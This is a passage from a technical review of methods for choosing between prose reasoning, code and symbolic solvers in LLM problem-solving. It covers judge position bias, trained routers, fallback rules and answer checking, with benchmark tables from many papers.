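Codex chose the prose solution on 71.9% of these questions when it came first and on 17.3% when it came second, so at least 54.6% of its verdicts depended on the order. In both orders, though, Codex chose prose more often when the prose was right than when it was wrong. With prose first, it chose prose on 89% of the questions where the prose was right and 62% of those where it was wrong. With prose second, the figures were 40% and 4%.

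ChatGPT, by contrast, chose the prose on about 80% to 90% of the discordant questions, whether the prose came first or second. With the prose first, it chose the program on only about 25 of some 248 questions, and about 20 of those choices were right. Its whole gain came from choosing the program on those questions. GPT-4 was more balanced, although it got about six fewer of the 41 questions that only the prose got right when the prose came second.

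The headline results use the higher-scoring order for each model. The average over both orders is 72.3% for Codex, 82.1% for ChatGPT and 95.4% for GPT-4, which reduces the gains to about 0.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points. Shuffling the order at random should give roughly these gains on average.

In all three cases, however, the higher-scoring order lists the more accurate method first. A bias towards the first option is then a sensible default, because it makes the model less likely to choose the weaker method's solution without a strong reason. A developer could choose the order this way without seeing the test answers, as long as a trial run clearly showed which method was more accurate. A small trial would be enough for Codex, where the gap is seven points, but it could easily pick the wrong method for GPT-4, where the gap is 0.6 points.

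### Order bias in newer models

The order of the answers still affects newer judges (language models that compare answers). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judges was from choosing the first answer 50% of the time. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger models and those trained to reason generally had smaller gaps, but those of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were still at least five points.

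An average like this can hide position bias, because a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others looks balanced overall. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to even, but the order of the answers had a statistically significant effect on its verdicts for 24 of the 29.

The direction of the bias also varies. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the questions in the same experiment. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model chose the second option in 273 of the 329 cases that showed position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option more strongly, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was close to neutral. So a developer cannot look up a model's bias once and correct for it everywhere. Listing the better method first would backfire with a selector that favours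 the last option.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models judge which of two texts is easier for students and found position bias mostly when the texts were close in difficulty. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also describes the bias as strongest when two answers are close in quality. A right and a wrong solution to a word problem differ greatly in quality, but they may differ by only one operation, and a model that misses it has little other basis for choosing. None of these measurements compares a program with a prose solution, so they show that position bias persists but not how large it is when a model chooses between the two.

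The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. If the verdicts agree, the system follows them. If they conflict, it would naturally default to the method with the better record, here the program. This would probably not have improved on Codex's best result. Suppose that position can only favour the first solution. Any prose solution that wins when listed second would then also win when listed first, so two calls would return the same answers as one call with the program first.

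The second call is still useful when nobody knows which way a selector is biased, and it would have added only about 14% to the cost of a pass in the ChatGPT experiment. It also shows which verdicts are unstable, so the system can generate more solutions for those questions. Another approach is to train the bias away. The survey describes a method that rewards a judge both for being right and for reaching the same verdict in both orders.

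### Judges that favour the stronger solver

Judging mathematics remains difficult even after controlling for the order of the solutions. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models judge pairs of prose solutions from different models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The judge had to classify each pair as both right, neither right, only the first right or only the second right. When exactly one solution was right, the best judge gave the correct verdict 78% of the time on GSM8K, 69% on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems and 80% on MATH.

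The judges tended to choose the more capable model's answer, even when it was wrong. When only the weaker model was right, which is the only case where selection can improve on the stronger model, they often picked the right answer less than 20% of the time. Over all pairs, following the judge's choices beat the better of the two models by an average of 0.9 points with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge and 0.3 with Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote over the two models' answers and the judge model's own answer worked at least as well on average.

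Stephan and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason. They trained simple classifiers on word choice and patterns of parts of speech in the two solutions, without any information about whether the mathematics was right. These classifiers predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This offers one explanation for ChatGPT's steady preference for prose over code, but it does not prove that the judges ignored the reasoning, because good style and good mathematics often go together.

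Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, suggest another explanation, which is that code is hard for a model to judge. They trained models to score solutions to programming tasks and found that the scores for different programs were too similar to separate good from bad. The models chose better when they also saw a description of each program in words. For programs by Llama 3 on a set of basic Python tasks, the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose from 63.3% to 72.7%. Word problems need much shorter programs, which may be easier to judge.

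### Selectors after 2023

*eMoT* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a close successor to the 2023 procedure. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes a prose answer and a program, accepts the result if they agree, and otherwise reviews both. Unlike the selector in most of the 2023 experiments, the model sees the program's output. Removing the review lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K, 1.1 on SVAMP and 2.1 on GSM-Hard, so the gains from the review are similar in size to those of 2023.

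The choice can be an odd one, as in a GSM-Hard case where Wendi needs 60 cups of feed a day for her chickens and has already given them 6,887,508. The model must work out how much the last meal should contain. The chain-of-thought answer is 0, the program returns −6,887,448, and the model picks the program's answer. The paper counts this as correct because it follows the arithmetic, though most people would choose 0.

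To check prose solutions in mathematics, Liang and colleagues sampled many of them, had a second model translate each one into a program, and discarded any whose answer did not match the program's. A model trained on about 260,000 correct and incorrect solutions then scored the rest. In a test on 100,000 solutions, half of them correct, the filter kept 90% of the correct ones and let through 20% of the wrong ones. Translating the prose worked better than having the second model write its own program, perhaps because translation is easier.

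The filter is less useful when the solver is strong. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the error rates stay the same, it discards about 89 correct solutions and only 80 wrong ones. The results broadly fit this pattern. On 500 MATH problems, the filter raised the trained scorer's accuracy from 32.8% to 39.2% on solutions by Gemma 7B, a weak model, but lowered it from 50.8% to 50.0% on solutions by the stronger Phi-3 14B. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B gained less than 0.1 points.

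A scorer that reads one solution at a time can't be biased by their order, but it can't compare them either. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, found that comparing several solutions worked significantly better than judging each in isolation. Their method, GenSelect, trains a model to read summaries of up to 16 solutions, reason about them and pick one. For training, they kept about 566,000 comparisons in which another model had picked a correct solution. Summaries seem to be enough, since *GenSelect* (2025) reports no significant benefit from showing the full reasoning instead.

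Moshkov and colleagues tested GenSelect on 64 solutions per problem, repeatedly choosing from groups of 16 and voting over the choices. With their 14-billion-parameter model, GenSelect got 72.4% on competition problems from Harvard and MIT, compared with 70.9% for a plain majority vote. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it got 14.1%, compared with 11.5%. The two methods scored the same on two smaller competition sets. A selector with 32 billion parameters did no better overall than the 14-billion model choosing among its own solutions. All the candidates were tool-integrated solutions, so the experiment shows that training helps a model choose between solutions, but doesn't test whether it helps a model choose between prose and programs.

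Comparing 16 solutions at once also risks more position bias, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found grows with the number of candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares exactly two. Its trained judge reasons at length before choosing, so the reasoning can affect the choice, unlike in the 2023 prompt. Training can also make a very small model a useful selector. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to select by trial and error on mathematics and code, then beat both majority voting and the same model prompted without this training.

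All of these selectors return one of the candidates, so none can be more accurate than the oracle. *ReSolve* (2026) removes that limit by adding new solutions to the pool. When its candidate solutions disagree, a model checks them and may repair a faulty one or finish an incomplete one. The system can therefore be right when every original candidate was wrong. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so its accuracy may be higher or lower than the oracle's.

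## Can the method be chosen from the question alone?

A pre-solution router avoids generating a second solution, but it has no solutions to check for mistakes. It has to predict from the question's wording which method is likely to make one.

To build such a router, developers usually solve a set of training questions with every method, label each question with a method that got it right, and train a classifier to predict the label from the question. Solving every question several times takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once. Alternatively, developers can skip the training and prompt a language model to choose, giving it a description of each method and perhaps a few examples of good choices.

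### Choosing the labels

A question has an obvious label only if exactly one method solves it, and often several do. In *HYBRIDMIND*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) built routers for MATH and FOLIO, using GPT-4o to solve the questions. On MATH, prose solved 77.0% of the test questions, Python programs solved 62.0%, and at least one of the two solved 82.8%. Both methods solved 56.2%, about two thirds of the questions that either could solve. When several methods solved a training question, Han and colleagues picked one at random as its label.

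With two methods, random labels add noise but no bias. The questions that both methods solve split evenly between the two labels, so the more common label still belongs to the method that is right more often. With three or more methods, random labels can lead a classifier to choose a worse method. Suppose that, for some kind of question, methods A and B solve the same 60% of questions, C alone solves another 35%, and no method solves the remaining 5%. A and B are then each the label for 30% of the questions, and C is the label for 35%. A classifier that predicts the most common label chooses C and is right 35% of the time, although A or B would be right 60% of the time.

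Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-Solve*, label each question with the successful method that uses the fewest tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). This biases the router towards methods that use few tokens. If a short answer works on 40% of some kind of question, and a longer method works on 70%, including most of that 40%, the short answer can still be the label more often because it is chosen whenever both work. Zhou and colleagues give rare labels extra weight in training, which may offset some of this bias.

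If every method fails on a question, Han and colleagues leave it out of the training data but count it as an error in the test. The router loses little guidance, since no choice would have helped, but only 300 to 400 of the 532 training tasks remain for each model. They thought it would be more rigorous to predict each method's success separately, with a yes-or-no label for each, but gave this up because the labels were too unbalanced.

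### A gain on logic questions

Han and colleagues compare four methods: prose, programs, and two mixtures. One mixture writes code first and then reasons about it in prose, and the other outlines a solution in prose before writing code. On FOLIO, the programs are translations into first-order logic, which is designed for statements about "all" and "some". Both mixtures did badly on FOLIO, so the router chose only between prose and logic there.

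The best router was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than the solver. Its prompt described the weaknesses of each method and included two examples of good choices. Routing with it reached 76.55% accuracy, compared with 70.35% for prose alone and 70.80% for logic alone. The test set has only 226 questions, so these results are easier to judge as counts. The table also shows results for FOLIO's two parts, WikiLogic and HybLogic. WikiLogic questions take up to five reasoning steps, and HybLogic questions take five to eight.

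| Method | WikiLogic (111) | HybLogic (115) | All (226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 89 | 70 | 159 |
| First-order logic | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Vote over eight prose answers | 91 | 76 | 167 |
| Prose for WikiLogic, logic for HybLogic | 89 | 80 | 169 |
| Best router | 88 | 85 | 173 |
| Perfect choice | 103 | 96 | 199 |

Exactly one method was right on 79 questions, and the router picked it on 53 of them, or 67%. It needed only 51% to match the better single method, because prose and logic were almost equally accurate. The router also beat a vote over eight prose answers by six questions. A lead that small could easily be chance, but the router takes much less computation, since it needs one solution and one short extra call instead of eight solutions.

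Much of the gain comes from distinguishing the two parts of FOLIO. A fixed rule that used prose for WikiLogic and logic for HybLogic would have got 169 questions right, only four fewer than the router. The prompt nearly describes this rule, because it includes warnings that prose is error-prone on logically difficult questions and that logic is a poor fit for nuanced language. The router chose logic for 84 of the 115 HybLogic questions and 9 of the 111 WikiLogic questions.

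There are also signs that the router can tell, to some extent, which questions suit logic and which suit prose. Han and colleagues report that it chose logic for 23 of the 26 HybLogic questions that only logic got right, and the totals imply that it also chose logic for 8 of the 16 that only prose got right. However, they compared their prompts on the test questions themselves. A plain instruction got 161 right, adding the weaknesses lowered that to 157, and adding the two examples raised it to 173. Their main comparison contains eleven routers, with scores from 153 to 173, and the highest score is probably due in part to luck.

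### Almost none on mathematics

On MATH, the best router was a small Llama model that Han and colleagues trained on the labels. It raised accuracy from 76.98% with prose alone to 77.5%, about 26 more correct answers out of 5,000. They report a gain of 1.3 points in their abstract, but the averages in their results table differ by 0.5 points. At least one of the four methods was right on 87.3% of the questions, so the router achieved about a twentieth of the gain possible with perfect choices.

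The router chose prose on 94% of the questions. A version that could choose only between prose and programs scored the same as prose in all seven topics, so it had apparently learned to pick prose every time. Prompting a model to act as the router did no better, with accuracy of 76.6% for GPT-4o and 71.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the winner on FOLIO.

Han and colleagues suggest that Python programs resemble prose reasoning more closely than logical formulas do, which makes programs and prose harder to tell apart. Another reason is the large difference in accuracy. Only prose was right on 20.8% of the questions, and only the program was right on 5.8%. On the questions where exactly one was right, a router has to choose correctly more than 78% of the time to match prose, compared with 51% on FOLIO.

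### Six methods and ten benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a router on a wider mix of tasks, taken from ten benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and web research. They tested four models, including GPT-5, and six methods: a direct answer; a chain of thought; ReCode, which writes and runs programs; ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls; a method that plans before acting; and one that criticises and revises its own answer.

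They converted each task into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and added 22 simple features, such as the task's length and its benchmark. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, then predicted which method to use. They trained a separate router for each model and tested it on 229 other tasks from the same benchmarks.

| Share of test tasks solved (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
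|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a direct answer | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed method | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
| Router, simple features only | 59.4 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 34.9 | 51.1 |
| Router, embedding and features | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Perfect choice | 72.9 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

The router beats the best fixed method by 2.8 points on average. Zhou and colleagues report that it recovers 26% of the gap between the direct answer and a perfect choice of method. If the gap is measured from the best fixed method instead, the figure is 15%. The perfect-choice score is based on one run of each of six methods, so luck inflates it somewhat, as it does every oracle score.

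The simple features include the benchmark's name, and Zhou and colleagues describe routers that use only these features as little more than a majority vote within each benchmark. Adding the embedding raised the average by 2.0 points with logistic regression, but by only 0.8 with a small neural network. The router seems to learn something from the task text, but one point is only two or three tasks per model. The test also included no unfamiliar benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller for new kinds of questions.

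This experiment only partly tests code against prose. The router chose ReCode for three of GPT-5's 229 tasks (1.3%) and for 6% to 11% of tasks with the other models. Four of the six methods, including ReCode, can also search the web. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires looking things up, ReAct solved 72% of tasks with GPT-5 and the direct answer solved 28%. Much of that difference comes from web search. On 100 MATH problems, ReCode and the direct answer both scored 86%.

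The clearest benefit is lower token use. With GPT-5, the router used about 7,000 tokens per task, compared with 14,000 for ReAct (the best fixed method) and 3,500 for the direct answer. It chose the direct answer on two thirds of the tasks.

### Routers among symbolic solvers

Choosing between formal languages produces much larger gains, at least when the test mixes different kinds of question. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose one of three languages for each question and then translate the question into it. The options were first-order logic, logic programming, which suits chains of if-then rules, and Boolean satisfiability, which suits puzzles with many constraints. On 300 questions drawn equally from three benchmarks, this method scored 96.0%, compared with 79.67% for first-order logic, the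 best single language.

Most of this gain comes from recognising the benchmark. One of the three, LogicalDeduction, consists of puzzles about putting objects in order. First-order logic solved 42% of them and satisfiability solved 90%. First-order logic did best on the other two benchmarks, with 98.8% and 95.5%. A rule that used satisfiability for the ordering puzzles and first-order logic for everything else would score about 95%. Within each benchmark, the router beat the best single language by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

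The prompt also makes recognition easy by recommending satisfiability for spatial and ordering problems and giving "X is to the left of Y" as a typical pattern. The gain over first-order logic is 16.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give it as 25% in their abstract, but that figure is the gain in percentage points over a random choice.

Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, extend the choice to four solvers and five benchmarks, one of which involves matching patients with clinical trials. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time. The whole system solved 92.1% of a mixed test set, compared with 29.0% when solvers were assigned at random. The expected solver is the same for every question in a benchmark, so the 98.0% measures how well GPT-4o recognises the type of problem. It doesn't show whether another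 solver would have done better on a particular question.

Choosing the right solver helps little if the model can't write in that solver's language. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters picked the expected solver 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, but its system answered only 12.6% of the mixed questions correctly. The model mostly failed to write formulas that the solver could read. After Xu and colleagues trained the model on about 5,000 translations by GPT-4o, the system answered 50.1% correctly.

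The router must always choose a formal language. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 76.0% without a solver and 69.1% with one. In the run without a solver, it answered directly, and its only hint was the type of reasoning the question called for. A router that could also choose prose might have scored higher on FOLIO.

*SymbolLKG* (2026) bases the choice on more than the question's wording. It first turns the question into a graph of facts, rules and constraints. If the graph contains many constraints, it uses Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic and combinatorial puzzles well. It separately handles questions made up mostly of rules without numbers. This makes the reason for each choice easy to inspect, but the choice still depends on the type of problem.

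### Letting the model choose

A router would be simplest to build if the model could choose the method itself. Zhou and colleagues tested this by describing the six methods to each model and asking it to pick one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.8%, slightly above the 55.5% of its best fixed method. The two Qwen models scored below their best fixed methods, with 42.4% against 50.7% and 27.5% against 32.8%. They chose ReAct on nearly half of the tasks, including knowledge questions that needed no tools.

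Zhou and colleagues report two different results for GPT-5. In the main text, GPT-5 scores 67.1% when it chooses its own method, which beats the trained router's 64.2%. In an appendix table, it scores 60.3%, exactly the score for always answering directly. They also report in one place that GPT-5 chose direct answers on 65% of the tasks, and in another that it did so on all of them. The two scores probably come from different runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that every model's own choices trail the trained router, which is true only with the lower score. Their abstract and the *Select-then-Solve* listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning both give this conclusion alongside the higher score.

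In an earlier experiment, described in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) asked six models to rate their confidence in solving a task with code and with prose, then use the method they rated higher. The researchers divided each method's score on a task by the best method's score on that task, and averaged the results over up to 14 tasks. Choosing by confidence averaged 69.4 across the models, lower than always using prose (73.9) or always using code (77.2).

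GPT-4o was the exception. It scored 86.9 when it chose by confidence and about 80 with either fixed method. The stronger o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 75 when it chose and 93.3 when it always used code, though it was tested on only five tasks. So general ability does not guarantee that a model can choose well. Liu and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that the planner in their switching system lowered accuracy when it chose a method without later checks.

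### When models use code unprompted

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues also studied what models do when they aren't told which method to use. OpenAI's Code Interpreter lets a model choose whether to run code while answering. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in prose and very large ones with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too long to multiply in prose but for which it often didn't use code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 started using code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right.

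The same thing happened in Game 24, where the task is to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o worked in prose every time and solved 18%, while GPT-4o-mini mostly used code and solved 62%. The paper calls this inverse scaling, because the larger model does worse, and attributes it to larger models being overconfident in their prose reasoning. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments don't measure confidence directly in this setting. The larger model wrote fewer programs for these tasks but was no worse at writing them.

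Accuracy can depend more on the prompt than on the choice between code and prose. GPT-4o solved only 5% of the Game 24 puzzles when the prompt asked for nothing but code. Models given this instruction often wrote programs that tested a guess instead of searching through the possible combinations. With a longer standard prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, GPT-4o solved 88%. A router trained on programs from one prompt may therefore choose badly with another.

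The confidence ratings were one of three remedies that Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues tried. Another was to encourage Code Interpreter to use code more often, which raised GPT-4o's average from 83.5 to 85.7 but lowered the averages of the two smaller models. The third was to solve each task both ways and have the model combine the two answers. It averaged 79.5, the best of the ten methods in the study, but it loses the main advantage of choosing in advance, which is that each task has to be solved only once.

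### Later attempts to steer the choice

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to guide GPT-4o on 37 tasks, most of them puzzles and exercises in manipulating text or numbers. As a comparison, they trained the same small model to make a single choice between code and prose. With this one-step router, GPT-4o averaged 77.9 on the same kind of normalised score, compared with 69.6 when it always used code and 52.1 when it always used prose. On the nine tasks that were not in the training data, it averaged 72.1 with the router and 63.2 with code alone.

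Choosing between prose and code can't account for the whole gain. On a puzzle about filling a grid with letters, GPT-4o solved none of 100 cases in prose and 12 with code, but 31 with the router. On Game 24, it solved 23 in prose and 11 with code, so even a perfect choice between those answers could have solved at most 34. With the router, it solved 43. At least on these tasks, GPT-4o must have produced better solutions with the router's guidance than with the fixed prompts.

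On ordinary mathematics, however, the router was less accurate than either method used alone. It averaged 79.0% over GSM-Hard and two topics from MATH, geometry and counting, compared with 81.7% for always using code and 80.0% for always using prose.

Chen, Hao and colleagues got their best result, 86.4, by letting the small model check GPT-4o's answers and change its advice over several rounds. The benefit was smaller in a later test, reported in *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where the same model gave the advice and solved the task. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 37 test tasks rose from 62.4% with prose to 64.4% with the advice. Training the answering model to decide when to run code helped far more, raising the accuracy of an older Qwen model of the same size from 44.1% to 72.4%.

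*TUMIX* (2025) avoids the choice by running agents in parallel that use prose, code and web search. It reports an average improvement of 3.55% over the best earlier methods, and finds that varied agents are more accurate and use less compute than repeated samples from the single best agent. Like the combined answers of 2024, this requires several solutions per question.

For some tasks, the same method can be chosen for every question. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, finding paths through networks and multiplying long numbers. Running programs solved 48.8% of the problems, and reasoning in prose solved 17.2%. When the models worked through their own programs in prose instead of running them, they solved 17.4%. Running the program was right and working through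 it was wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.6%. At these rates, a router would have to choose correctly more than 95% of the time to beat running the program every time, and even a perfect router would gain only 1.6 points.

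## What does checking an answer and switching method add?

A router that chooses a method in advance must keep the result, even if the program crashes. A system that checks the answer can try another method when it finds an error. How much this helps depends on which errors the check can detect and how well the next method handles the questions passed to it.

### Falling back to prose

The simplest kind of switching is fallback, which uses a second method only when the first fails. In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models on 260,000 mathematics examples, some with prose solutions and some with programs. The models reason in prose by default and write a program when the prompt asks for one. The system prompts for a program first and uses prose only if Python cannot execute the program.

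Across nine test sets, this fallback rule raised each of the six models' average scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points over programs alone. The largest model averaged 49.2% with prose, 60.1% with programs and 63.4% with fallback. Much of the gain came from NumGLUE, a varied set of arithmetic tasks, where fallback added 9 to 13 points. On GSM8K, it added less than one point for five of the six models.

In principle, fallback cannot lower accuracy on questions with open answers, because it only fills in missing answers. Yue and colleagues write that fallback improved every test set, but the smallest Llama 2 model dropped from 48.2% to 41.2% on SimulEq, a set of problems with simultaneous equations. The two figures may come from different runs, or one may be a misprint, so small gains on single test sets are weak evidence.

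*Logic-LM* applies the same rule to logic questions. If the solver cannot read the model's formulas, the system returns a chain-of-thought answer. The table shows the percentage of questions whose formulas ran, and the percentage of those that were answered correctly. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter contain computer-generated deduction problems, and AR-LSAT contains questions from the US Law School Admission Test.

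| Test set | GPT-3.5: ran | GPT-3.5: right when run | GPT-4: ran | GPT-4: right when run | GPT-4: with fallback | GPT-4: prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.4 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 98.8 |
| ProofWriter | 87.3 | 73.6 | 99.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| FOLIO | 66.7 | 61.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| AR-LSAT | 11.3 | 57.7 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 35.1 |

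On AR-LSAT, two thirds of GPT-4's formulas failed to run, so the system answered most questions by chain of thought, without the guarantee of a solver's derivation. The figures imply that chain of thought got about 35% of those questions right, the same as on the whole test set. The system's gain over chain of thought alone therefore came from the third of the questions whose formulas ran.

This check passes any formula that runs, even one that misstates the problem. On PrOntoQA, every formula GPT-4 wrote could be run, so the system never used its fallback, and it scored almost 16 points below prose reasoning.

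The solver's error messages can help the model repair a formula that doesn't run. With these repairs, the share of GPT-4's formulas that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8% on FOLIO and from 32.6% to 39.8% on AR-LSAT. Accuracy on the formulas that ran fell slightly, to 79.9% on FOLIO and 58.8% on AR-LSAT. *Logic-LM* points out that a formula that runs can still misrepresent the question.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran Logic-LM with five recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. On average, Logic-LM beat short prose reasoning by 2.2 points on FOLIO and by 8.9 on ProverQA, a harder set of deduction problems. It was 5.4 points worse than prose on ProofWriter and 1.7 worse on PrOntoQA. The ProofWriter result reverses the advantage Logic-LM had with GPT-4 in 2023, at least with these models and prompts.

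### A more tolerant fallback

A single malformed formula is often enough to stop a solver. To tolerate such mistakes, SSR, the system in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaces a malformed formula with a placeholder that is always true and so adds no information. The system falls back to prose only if the translation needs more than one placeholder or the formula for the question itself is malformed.

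SSR also handles formulas that run but contradict each other. It weights each formula by how confident the model was when writing it, and keeps the consistent set with the highest total weight. If several answers remain possible, the solver looks for a missing fact that would settle the question. The model then judges whether the problem or common sense supports that fact.

With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the solver handled 158 of 200 ProofWriter questions and got 149 right, or 94%. The model answered the other 42 in prose and got 23 right, or 55%. On LogicalDeduction, the solver got 82% of its questions right, and the model got 54% of the rest right in prose. But the questions left for prose were harder. When the model answered every question in prose, it scored 58.1% on ProofWriter and 63.2% on LogicalDeduction, both higher than its scores on the questions left for prose. Wang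 and colleagues conclude that problems a model cannot translate also tend to be harder for it to solve in prose.

For FOLIO, the paper lists 137 correct answers out of 199, which is 68.8%, but reports an accuracy of 64.6% elsewhere, so one of the figures must be wrong. If 64.6% is correct, SSR barely improved on prose reasoning, which scored 64.5%.

The gains were larger with GPT-5.4. On ProofWriter, SSR scored 98.6%, compared with 87.1% for prose and 95.0% for Logic-LM. On FOLIO, SSR scored 78.1%, prose 74.5% and Logic-LM 76.4%. Logic-LM's simpler method therefore achieved most of the improvement over prose on ProofWriter and about half of it on FOLIO. Wang and colleagues limited every response to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut some prose reasoning short and lowered the prose scores.

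### Plan, solve, check, switch

A more ambitious system checks the answer as well as whether the code ran. Liu and colleagues built one in 2023 and named it XoT. It has three methods: prose, programs, and equation-of-thought, in which the model writes a system of linear equations for SymPy to solve. It works as follows:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the question and picks a method that it has not yet tried.
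2. **Solve.** It writes one solution with that method, without using any earlier failed attempt.
3. **Check.** The system tests the solution.
4. **Switch.** If the solution fails, the system returns to step 1.
5. **Stop.** If the solution passes, the system returns its answer. If no methods are left, it returns the last answer it produced.

The planner's prompt recommends programs for reasoning forwards from known numbers, and equations for questions with an unknown, especially one at the start. The question about Mia's marbles is clearly of the second kind.

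The check has two parts. Passive verification checks only whether the code ran without an error. Active verification tests the answer against the question. The model receives the question and the value of every variable in the solution, but not the expressions that produced those values, so it cannot simply repeat the original reasoning. It then writes the question's conditions as an assertion, a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. The system adds the assertion to the solution and runs both.

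Suppose that the faulty program for Mia has returned 18.67. Passive verification accepts this because the code ran. For active verification, the model could write:

```python
assert answer - answer / 3 - given_later == marbles_left
```

The left side comes to 8.44 and the right side to 10, so the check fails and the system switches to another method. With the correct answer of 21, both sides are 10. The check works because testing a number is easier here than finding it. It can still miss an error if the model misreads the question the same way in both the solution and the assertion.

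Prose answers get neither check, because they contain no variables whose values an interpreter can extract. The planner is therefore meant to start with programs or equations, and prose is mainly a last resort. On GSM8K, 56.7% of the final answers came from programs, 28.3% from equations and 15% from prose.

### Results on word problems

Liu and colleagues measured XoT's accuracy (in %) with gpt-3.5-turbo on nine sets of word problems. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, and the last four sets contain easy one- or two-step problems.

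| Test set | Prose | Programs | Equations | XoT | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 77.2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| SVAMP | 79.5 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 83.6 | 92.7 |
| AQuA | 55.1 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
| Algebra | 81.5 | 62.5 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 42.4 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| AddSub | 88.4 | 88.4 | 71.6 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| SingleOP | 93.4 | 93.4 | 75.4 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
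| SingleEQ | 94.3 | 98.1 | 85.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| MultiArith | 97.5 | 97.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Average | 79.14 | 78.59 | 69.73 | 84.63 | 91.31 |

On average, XoT scored 5.5 points higher than prose, the best single method overall, and also scored higher than a simple vote over the three methods' answers. But a developer who knew which test set a question came from could use the best method for that set, such as programs for GSM-Hard and equations for Algebra. XoT scored 2.8 points higher on average than this approach, about 30% of what a perfect choice would have gained.

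On MATH, XoT scored 42.81%, compared with 35.77% for prose, 25.79% for programs and 47.35% for a perfect choice between the two. It used only prose and programs there, with only the passive check, because the problems were too complex for linear equations. So the 7-point gain over prose came from little more than switching methods when the first one failed that check.

The scores suggest that such a simple check worked so well because the program usually failed to produce a usable answer on questions that only prose got right. If the system tried programs first, it kept all the correct programs, since those ran, and prose added the remaining 17.0 points. Prose could have added at most 21.6 points, so the program must have failed to produce a usable answer on about four fifths of the questions that only prose got right. On GSM8K, by contrast, only 2.4% of the programs failed to run, and XoT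 with only the passive check scored 80.4%, barely above prose.

### Where the gain comes from

The planner improved accuracy only slightly. When Liu and colleagues removed it and always tried equations first, then programs, then prose, the average over the nine sets was 84.29%, 0.3 points lower. The planner's main benefit was to save some work. On GSM8K, it raised the share of questions that needed only one attempt from 57.2% to 68.8% and reduced the average number of attempts from 1.58 to 1.46.

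When the planner chose between programs and equations and the system returned the chosen method's answer without checking it, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.5%, below the 77.2% for programs alone. With the checks restored, the same two methods scored 79.4%. On SVAMP, the checks raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.3%.

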